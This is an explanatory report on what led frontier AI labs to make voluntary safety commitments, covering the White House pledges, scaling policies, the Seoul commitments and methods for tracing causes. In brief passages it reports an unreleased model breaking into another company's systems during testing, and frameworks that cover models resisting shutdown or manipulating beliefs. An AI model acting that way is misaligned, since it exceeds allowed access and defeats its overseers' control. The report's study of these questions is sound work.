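# What caused frontier AI labs to adopt their safety commitments

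## What did the labs promise, and when?

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made a series of public promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the strictest cases, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. No law required the early promises, which the companies made during a commercial race. The success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, led technology companies around the world to invest billions of dollars in models of their own, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

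A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. That threshold rises quickly. In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) placed it above OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan.

In this report, a safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company had no legal duty to make at the time. Officials asked for several of these promises, but they were still voluntary because a company could have refused without breaking the law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, now requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework of a kind that the first companies published by choice. A policy revised in 2026 is therefore voluntary only where it goes further than the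 statute.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House and announced eight promises that the administration had obtained from them. The companies, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They undertook to:

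1. test their models before release, with staff and outside experts trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (the trade calls this red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report faults, for instance by offering prizes;
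5. develop watermarks or similar signals for AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what important new models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The testing promise was the most detailed. It covered whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control physical equipment, or copy itself. If a company found one of these abilities, the text required at most a public report and did not require the company to withhold the model.

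The companies also kept the scope narrow. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and the companies intended all the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same ground. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the administration had given no method for holding anyone to account.

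Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not trying to build the world's most powerful general model, so promises about such models required very little of them.

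### Scaling policies

A scaling policy is a company document that specifies which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Companies use different names for it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was called ARC Evals until late 2023, introduced the idea that year. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, among other things, it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

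Suppose testers find that a new model gives a would-be maker of biological weapons that kind of help. The model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic must store the weights securely enough that criminals are unlikely to steal them and that even a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. It may not release the model until expert red-teamers have tried hard to get catastrophic help out of it and failed. If the model arrives before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic must pause training or delay release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The White House text contains no similar commitment.

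OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would grade each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and would release only models that scored medium or below.

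Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called the framework's thresholds Critical Capability Levels and set the first ones for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company would use "early warning" tests to detect when a model was approaching a threshold. It would then apply a mitigation plan that took into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which was a looser commitment than Anthropic's.

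### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including all seven companies from the first White House announcement, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other nine were IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

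The Seoul signatories restated most of the White House promises as current best practice. Their new promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do on reaching one. "In the extreme", a signatory would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

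Compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies. The twelve included ten of the original signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The policy from Cohere, an original signatory, had neither.

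### Revisions, and the pauses of 2026

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published the first versions of their policies in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and xAI published a draft. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework on 4 February. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its summit promises, which pointed to its existing framework.

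The labs with older policies kept rewriting them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025. That version has a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, and it also covers models that might resist their operators' attempts to shut them down.

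Anthropic's revisions loosened some commitments and added others. The October version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it widened an escape clause, so that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that a lab stopping alone would fall behind and less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place, turned several stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised a public risk report every three to six months.

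Actual pauses came later that year. In August OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical threshold for the first time, for cyberattack ability (*Path to Astra*). A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*). During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the written safety argument that it thinks should precede any further frontier training.

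Six companies signed a second set of White House promises in the same week, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves", though the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

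On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic had removed the pause clause from its policy nine months earlier, so it cannot have been honouring that clause. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this rule as experimental. On the same day OpenAI proposed that all labs accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to the analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

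| Date | Companies | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT |
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Make the eight White House commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Join the White House commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first RSP |
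| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes the Preparedness Framework (trial version) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes the Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Make the Seoul commitments |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Revises the RSP and widens its escape clause |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Issues framework version 2 |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | Publish their first scaling policies |
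| April 2025 | OpenAI | Issues Preparedness Framework version 2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Issues framework version 3 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Issues RSP version 3 and drops the commitment to pause |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Issues framework version 3.1, with lower warning levels |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a pause in some training and a rewrite of its framework |
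| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Announces a training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes capability limits for all labs |

### The puzzle

These companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, yet they accepted limits that could set them back when no one could force them to. They knew about this risk. Anthropic expected the level 3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Dragan and colleagues conceded that Google DeepMind's safeguards might slow innovation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely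 more than a few months apart.

Much of the burden of the early promises would come later, though, which makes them less surprising. The White House commitments on particular models did not apply to any product then on sale. Anthropic (2023), announcing the RSP, assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of Claude. Google DeepMind wrote its framework for risks that it considered beyond the reach of existing models. A company gives up little when it makes such a promise but may have to give up more later, and Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 suggests that this difference matters. It is harder to explain why some companies went beyond general good intentions and wrote down specific conditions for stopping, which critics could later hold against them.

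There are seven possible causes. Each could have affected whether a company made a promise, when it did so, or what it wrote.

- Outside researchers, above all those at METR, designed the scaling policy and persuaded companies to adopt it.
- Governments asked for promises, first in Washington and then at international summits, and the companies preferred not to refuse.
- Rival labs copied one another once the first had published.
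- Employees who feared a catastrophe pressed their own managers for safeguards.
- Companies hoped to prevent, delay or soften laws by promising something first, a tactic known as pre-emption.
- Companies wanted customers, investors and the public to think them responsible.
- The models themselves behaved in ways that alarmed the people building them.

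## How can anyone tell what caused a company to make a promise?

More than one of the seven causes could have influenced the same company in the same month, and the people who made the decision may not know which mattered most. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the White House or METR, so any answer depends on an estimate of what the companies would have done otherwise. People who study wars and elections face the same problem and have developed ways to make such estimates less arbitrary.

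### Whether, when and with what content

The usual starting point is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without a supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference". To apply his test to a promise, we imagine that everything was the same until the moment of the supposed cause, remove that cause, and ask whether the company would still have made the promise. A later version of Lewis's test requires only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. This version suits companies, since few of their decisions are certain in advance.

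It is too coarse to ask only whether the company would still have made the promise, though. Lewis eventually rewrote his theory to cover whether, when and how an event happens, and an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows why it helps to separate these. Rain soaks a forest in December, so a fire that would have started in January starts in February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay, but very few would say that it caused the fire.

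A summit can affect when a company publishes a policy, usually by bringing the date forward. Suppose a company plans to publish a scaling policy by the summer but hurries it out in February because governments are about to meet. The summit accounts for the date. If the company takes its list of capability thresholds from a draft by outside researchers, those researchers account for much of the content. But the company may have wanted a policy for another reason, such as demands from its own staff. An official who says "they published because of our summit" and a researcher who says "they published our idea" can therefore both be right.

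A change of date alone can still matter a good deal, because a policy adopted a year early covers a year of models that would otherwise have been released without one.

All of this depends on correctly imagining what would have happened otherwise. Someone who thinks companies respond mainly to legal threats will picture a different 2023 from someone who thinks they follow their founders' convictions. Counterfactual predictions always rest on a theory like these, as the political scientist Van Evera points out in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, so the theory needs its own evidence.

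### Looking for the steps in between

The main method, which political scientists call process tracing, is to search a single case for the steps by which a cause would have produced the outcome. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, advise writing down beforehand what each rival explanation predicts: who should have known what, who should have talked to whom, and when. Otherwise investigators tend to examine their favourite explanation in depth and turn to the others only when some evidence does not fit it.

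Some predictions test an explanation better than others. Van Evera calls a prediction certain if the explanation clearly requires it, and unique if no rival explanation would lead us to expect it.

A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true, but could also be true if the claim is false. For example, a murder suspect who was out of town on the day of the murder is innocent, but plenty of innocent people were in town too. If outside researchers gave a company its capability thresholds, someone at the company must have encountered the researchers' idea before the company settled on its own version. The claim fails if a dated internal draft already contained the thresholds before any contact with the idea. Evidence that staff had read the researchers' proposal would support the claim only a little, because a published proposal is available to every lab, including those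 that ignore it.

A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but a suspect without one may also be guilty and have thrown it away. For a company, an email in which the chief executive tells the board to publish a safety policy before a committee votes on a bill, so that legislators will think the bill unnecessary, would come close to proving that the company wanted to pre-empt the bill. If no such email turns up, that may still have been the motive, since the executives could have discussed it by phone.

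An example with invented numbers shows that finding an email like this changes an observer's confidence much more than not finding one. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company made its promise to head off a law. If that was the motive, there is a 20% chance that such an email exists and comes to light. If it was not, the chance is 1%. Finding the email raises the observer's confidence to about 95% (0.20 ÷ 0.21), while failing to find it lowers confidence only to about 45% (0.80 ÷ 1.79).

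A press release that thanks the government for its leadership is weak evidence that the government caused the promise. If companies print such thanks 90% of the time when the government did cause the promise and 80% of the time when it did not, seeing them should raise a 50% estimate that the government was the cause to only 53%. Van Evera calls evidence this weak a straw in the wind, and says that most predictions are of this kind. The strongest evidence settles the matter either way, as film from a bank's security camera can in a robbery case. Full minutes of the board meeting that approved a policy, with each director's reasons, might come close to this.

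Disputes are often about which kind of evidence somebody has found. Van Evera's longer book, *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, recounts an argument over a meeting in December 1912 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders. One school of historians took the meeting as a smoking gun for a plot to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. An executive who boasts in an email about outwitting legislators may not mean it either. According to the political scientist Mahoney, considerable doubt of this sort reduces a hoop test or a smoking gun to a straw in the wind. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adds that the classification depends on what the investigator already knows and assumes.

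If nothing public mentions a particular motive for a lab's promise, that is only slight evidence against that motive. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's book, Alan Jacobs draws a stronger conclusion from silence about Germany's public pension scheme of 1889. The officials who designed it never discussed the danger that later governments would raid the fund. Jacobs treats this as significant because the transcripts are fairly complete, cover several bodies, and include people who would have gained by raising the point. Outsiders have no comparable set of records for a frontier lab.

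Anyone can read the wording of a promise. Jacobs suggests asking whether someone with the supposed motive would have written it that way. George W. Bush presented his 2001 tax cuts partly as a stimulus for a slowing economy, but most of the cuts came late and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend the money. Another study in the same chapter found that China joined arms-control agreements that required it to give up little military capability and rejected those with binding constraints.

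If an AI company made a promise because it feared its own models, it should have accepted clauses that could hurt it, such as a halt to training. A company that mainly wanted good publicity could have accepted only clauses that wouldn't hurt it. But several people with different motives usually shape a policy, so one document can contain both kinds of clause.

People also bring ideas with them when they join an organization. Jacobs cites research on the spread of John Maynard Keynes's economics in Britain, where the Treasury resisted it until the Second World War brought Keynesian economists into government. If a lab adopts capability thresholds soon after hiring a researcher who had argued for them, the researcher probably brought the idea. The inference fails if managers already wanted the policy and hired the researcher to make it look respectable.

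### Whose account to believe

Most accounts of these decisions come from people with something to gain. Bennett and Checkel recommend guessing a speaker's motives and discounting the testimony accordingly, then revising the guess based on what the speaker says. People are most convincing when they speak against their own interest. Warren Buffett's argument that rich Americans should pay more tax carries more weight than the same argument from someone on a moderate income.

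Applied to AI companies, this advice gives roughly the following order, with the strongest evidence first.

1. **Private records from the time**, such as emails, minutes and early drafts. Their writers had less reason to pose for the public. Yuen Foong Khong compared the historical analogies that American leaders used for the Vietnam War in public with those in documents declassified years later. The analogies matched, except that leaders mentioned France's disastrous experience in Vietnam only in private. Private records can mislead too, because people argue for effect inside organisations and somebody decides which papers outsiders get to see.
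2. **Participants' testimony against interest.** An executive might admit that the company acted only because a regulator threatened it, or an official might admit that the company had made up its mind before the government asked.
3. **Other public statements from the time**, including interviews and evidence to legislators. The speaker may be posing but does not yet know how events will turn out, and so cannot fit the story to them. Unprepared remarks are better than prepared ones.
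4. **Later recollection.** Jacobs warns that people who write memoirs or give interviews afterwards want to appear public-spirited. Memory also fades.
5. **Press releases.** Companies prepare them for customers, investors and legislators. A press release is good evidence of the date and wording of a promise and very poor evidence of the motive.

This is a rule of thumb. A detailed recollection that matches dated documents is worth more than one vague email.

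Different speakers also have different stories to sell.

| Speaker | Tempting story | What the speaker gains | More believable when the speaker admits that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | The company acted out of conscience | Trust from customers, recruits and legislators | A threatened law forced the decision |
| Government official | The companies promised because the government asked | Credit for a result without a new law | The companies had already planned to promise |
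| Outside researcher | The companies adopted the researcher's idea | Influence and funding | The company had its own draft first |
| Employee | Staff pressure changed the policy | Standing among colleagues, and a reason for having stayed | Managers would have acted anyway |
| Executive at a rival lab | The others copied us | A reputation for leadership | The rival's own policy was a copy |
| Critic of the industry | The promise was a trick to avoid regulation | Support for stricter laws | The promise cost the company something |

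A company can also benefit from crediting others for its promise. Crediting the White House flatters an administration that might otherwise regulate the company, and crediting independent researchers gives it some of their credibility. So when a company and a government agree that the government's request was decisive, both have an interest in saying so. Similarly, five news articles are not five independent sources if the reporters all spoke to the same official. Bennett and Checkel warn that apparently diverse sources may all go back to one or a few people with a reason to promote a particular explanation. Counting such sources separately makes an investigator overconfident in that explanation.

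### Why the order of events proves little

Van Evera points out that an explanation of a single event fails if the general claim behind it is false. A rooster's crow doesn't explain the sunrise that follows, because crowing doesn't cause sunrises. A timeline cannot supply the general claim. This is especially easy to forget in AI policy, where so much happens that almost any promise comes soon after something. Anthropic published its first RSP one week after the September announcement that eight more companies had joined the White House commitments. A company could hardly write so detailed a policy in a week, so the announcement is an unlikely cause despite the timing.

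Two events may also have a common cause. Sales of mittens and snow blowers both rise in winter, but neither increase causes the other. Similarly, the success of ChatGPT may have alarmed both government officials and lab employees. Government requests and company promises would then both have become more frequent even if the requests had no effect. To show that the requests mattered, an investigator needs evidence that shared alarm would not explain, such as a company promise that repeats an unusual phrase from a government letter.

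A promise can come before the law that prompted it, because a company that expects a law next year may make the promise this year. Signs of that expectation in legal advice or lobbying records from before the promise would be evidence of the law's influence. Jacobs similarly warns that in government decisions, people who act early often choose what they think those who act later will accept.

The order of events can rule out explanations. If a company finished its policy before an event that nobody foresaw, the event did not cause the policy.

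### When each of two causes would have been enough

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to produce a promise, a situation called overdetermination. The simple counterfactual test fails in such cases. If either cause alone were removed, the company would still have made the promise, so neither seems to have made a difference. The philosopher Hitchcock (2007) notes that many authors treat these cases as counterexamples to the test, and finds none of the attempted repairs entirely satisfactory.

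In a hypothetical case, outside researchers acting alone would have a 0.6 probability of getting a company to publish a scaling policy within a year, and a government acting alone would have a 0.5 probability. The two work independently, and nothing else could produce the policy. If both try, the company fails to publish only if both efforts fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the probability that it publishes is 0.8.

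Removing the researchers lowers the chance by 0.3, to 0.5, and removing the government lowers it by 0.2, to 0.6. These reductions add up to 0.5, but removing both causes would lower the chance by the full 0.8. The missing 0.3 is the probability that both efforts would have succeeded (0.6 × 0.5). In that case, removing only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit under the test.

Somebody looking back already knows that the policy appeared, so they would divide these figures by 0.8. This gives a probability of 0.375 that the policy depended on the researchers, 0.25 that it depended on the government, and 0.375 that either alone would have been enough. Turning the drops in probability of 0.3 and 0.2 into "60% researchers, 40% government" would be a mistake, because it hides the cases in which either alone would have been enough.

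Now suppose that the government took its idea from the researchers, and that without them the chance of a policy would fall to 0.2. While both are present, everything looks as it did before, and the chance is still 0.8.

| | Government had its own idea | Government took the idea from researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a policy with both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance without researchers | 0.5 | 0.2 |
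| Chance without government | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost of removing researchers | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of removing government | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The figures in the last column add up to 0.8 only by coincidence. If the government's chance without the researchers had been 0.1, the total would have been 0.9, which is more than the whole.

The researchers matter twice as much in the second case, but someone who saw only the company's dealings with each side could not tell the two cases apart. An investigator comparing the influence of governments and researchers therefore has to find out where the officials got their ideas. The same problem arises if a lab copies a rival that had copied the researchers, or if employees press for a proposal they read in the researchers' work. More than one of these explanations can be true, and in a 2019 addendum to the original article, Collier adopts Sherry Zaks's argument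 that rival explanations need not exclude one another.

Even when a company would have made a promise anyway, it may be possible to tell what caused the promise it actually made. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it and Billy's arrives a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. The philosopher David Lewis proposed finding the cause by imagining small changes to each throw. A slightly lighter rock from Suzy would have broken the bottle differently, while a slightly lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing. The changes must be small, because Billy's throw would also have mattered if he had thrown first.

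For a scaling policy, the equivalent question is whether the text would have changed if the researchers had recommended other thresholds or the government had asked for other tests. If a company closely followed the researchers' draft and did not use the government's list, it got its wording from the researchers, even if it would have published some policy without them.

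## Did the White House cause the commitments of July 2023?

The White House brought together seven competing companies, which accepted the same eight promises on the same day. They were very unlikely to do so without someone to bring them together. It is harder to say how much the White House changed what the companies meant to do. Officials may have pressed reluctant companies into new promises, or they may have mostly written down what the companies already did, in which case the government caused little more than the announcement.

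### Eleven weeks of drafting

White House officials were alarmed about AI before they had a plan for it. Levy (2024) reports in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him what the new AI could do. Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said in an interview that Fortune (2023) printed.

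Reed ran the administration's AI strategy, and his earlier career helps explain why it began with a request. In 2018 he helped negotiate California's privacy law, partly by spotting that Apple might be willing to talk. Politico's 2023 profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, reports that while advising a children's-media charity he came to believe that campaigners and government could make technology companies write new rules for their own industry. After a national privacy bill failed in 2022, people who wanted technology policy looked less to Congress and more to the White House, which had limited powers but could use them without Congress.

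On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and President Biden met with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. ITPro's *White House targets close relationship with AI CEOs on safety* reports that the executives committed to responsible AI development and further talks with the administration, but it lists no specific safeguards. Officials gave the companies a month to propose rules for their industry. Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they "might agree to", according to the Politico profile.

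So the government chose the timing and form of the commitments, and the companies supplied at least some of the first ideas. After the May meeting, the companies also asked for another on cybersecurity threats, and the White House held one. The promise to protect unreleased models from theft probably needed little pressure, since a company loses out when its model is stolen. Officials wanted that promise too. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that senior security officials had warned that China might steal leading models, and that the government had already briefed the labs on the danger.

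The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images looks more like the officials' idea. Reed told Politico that voice cloning kept him up at night, and he spoke repeatedly about people's ability to tell what is real. This evidence is only suggestive, because many people worried about faked voices and images in 2023.

ABC News (2023) reported that former President Barack Obama, whom the technology industry had long regarded as an ally, also contacted leaders of AI companies. According to an NBC News account relayed by The Blaze, he helped prepare the companies to sign. NBC's information came from aides to Obama and President Biden, who had reason to make both men look useful. If the account is right, friendly persuasion was part of the effort to get the companies to sign.

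When the companies signed on 21 July, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" (NPR, *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, 2023). The White House said it had "secured" them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) uses the word "brokered", which better describes how the commitments were drafted.

When critics called the commitments toothless, officials said they had got what they could in a month. That admission deserves more weight than the credit that came later. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, which announced Reed's return to the charity he had once advised, says he led an effort that "produced" the commitments. In July 2023 the charity's chief executive, James Steyer, had been sceptical, saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk"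 on voluntary pledges.

### What the companies did not have to give

Early drafts of the commitments would show who softened which terms. Without those drafts, the best evidence is the difference between the White House's summary and the text the companies accepted.

The summary says the companies would test their AI systems before release, but the White House text limits this to major public releases of models more powerful than any then on the market. The summary says users will know when content is AI-generated, but the text covers only sound and images, and excludes anything easy to recognise, such as an AI assistant's default voice. The summary also says it is vital that companies release model weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. The text covers the theft of unreleased weights and puts no condition on a company that wants to release its weights.

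The commitments take no position on whether companies should let anyone download their models. Meta did so with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories withheld theirs, sometimes citing the danger of misuse. Ee and O'Brien observe that the companies had reached no consensus on the matter, and that the text never explains how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A government dictating terms could have taken a side on both questions, but Reed's office needed wording that all seven companies would accept, and settling these questions would have required the largest concessions from some of them.

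The administration also toned down its own language. Its July summary referred to the "insidiousness" of AI's record on bias and privacy. By September, when eight more companies joined, the White House had changed this to the "potential magnitude" of the dangers.

### How much was new?

Observers disagreed from the start about whether the commitments would change what the companies did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told readers of *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) to expect "significant new security testing". The online-education company DeepLearning.AI suggested in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that the companies might already be following most of the list. The answer varies by promise, and also by company, because OpenAI had done more of this work in public than some of the others.

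| Commitment | Compared with practice before July 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models before release | **Partly old.** OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The shared list of dangers to test for was new. |
| 2. Share information about risks | **Mostly new.** Each company had to set up or join a forum for common standards. |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | **Hard to tell.** The standard was whatever protection a company already gave its most valuable secrets. |
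| 4. Encourage outsiders to report faults | **Partly old.** A company could simply add AI to an existing prize scheme. OpenAI had opened one in April 2023, but for ordinary software flaws and not for bad answers from its models. |
| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | **Mostly new.** The companies still had to develop the tools. |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | **Partly old.** OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks. A promise to do this for every major model in scope went further. |
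| 7. Give priority to research on social harms | **Too vague to tell.** The text names no budget, staff or result. |
| 8. Help with large problems such as cancer | **Too vague to tell.** The companies already advertised such uses. |

Even the new commitments may owe less to the White House than their novelty suggests. Five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Four large companies do not create such a body in five days, so they must have been planning it while the commitments were being drafted, or earlier. The promise to establish or join a forum may therefore have described something these four already intended to do. The government's endorsement was still useful to them, and Ee and O'Brien suggest that it could ease researchers' worries that competition law might limit cooperation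 between rivals on safety.

Amazon, Inflection and Meta are better evidence of the government's influence. They signed the White House text but were not among the forum's founders, so in July 2023 the government had recruited companies that the industry's own initiative had not. The White House also encouraged some of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, to let hackers test their systems at the DEF CON convention that August, according to NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*.

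Some signatories offered more than the text required, which counts against the view that officials forced unwilling companies to make the promises. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would support a government licensing regime for highly capable models. Anthropic announced on the day of the signing that it would share plans for "responsible scaling" in the coming weeks, although the White House text did not ask for a scaling policy. These offers may have been self-interested. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that established firms like rules they have helped to write because newcomers have no say in them.

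The later signatories had less opportunity to bargain. On the eve of the July announcement, officials would not confirm that any other company would join. Eight more joined in September, under the same eight headings, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The White House's invitation probably determined both whether and when these later companies made the commitments.

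If the White House had asked for nothing, OpenAI and its closest rivals would most likely still have tested their models and published reports, and the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum would most likely still have launched it. Probably no one else would have got Amazon, Inflection and Meta to accept the same text that summer. Promises on watermarks would probably have come later, from fewer companies. The White House's request therefore explains much more about when the companies made the commitments, and why they agreed to a common text, than about what the commitments contained.

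### What a refusal would have cost

Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but immediately added that it needed legislation. On the same day, he said the administration would ask Congress for the "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023), which suggests that it did not yet have the power to enforce them.

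The White House's most credible threat was an executive order on AI, which it said openly in July that it was preparing. But signing the commitments did not exempt a company from the order. As Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* recalls, the order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make AI companies share the results of safety tests with the government. Signing did bring influence. The White House later said that the order "built on" the commitments, so the companies that helped to write them had also worked on the starting point for the order. That influence was a good reason to take part, whether or not any company feared the consequences of refusing.

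The threat of legislation from Congress was weaker. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had set out a framework for AI legislation, and the law firm Pillsbury presents it as part of the background to the pledge. But Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, and Congress had just failed to pass a privacy law after years of trying. Tim Wu, who had worked on competition policy under Biden, told Politico that Congress was the "world's greatest football-snatcher-awayer". The companies' lobbyists presumably also knew that Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law.

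The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law became public in mid-July 2023, about a week before the signing. The news came too late to have started the talks, which began in May, and the inquiry concerned only one of the seven companies. It may have made OpenAI more eager to look responsible. Because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, the signatories also took on some legal risk by making public promises they might break.

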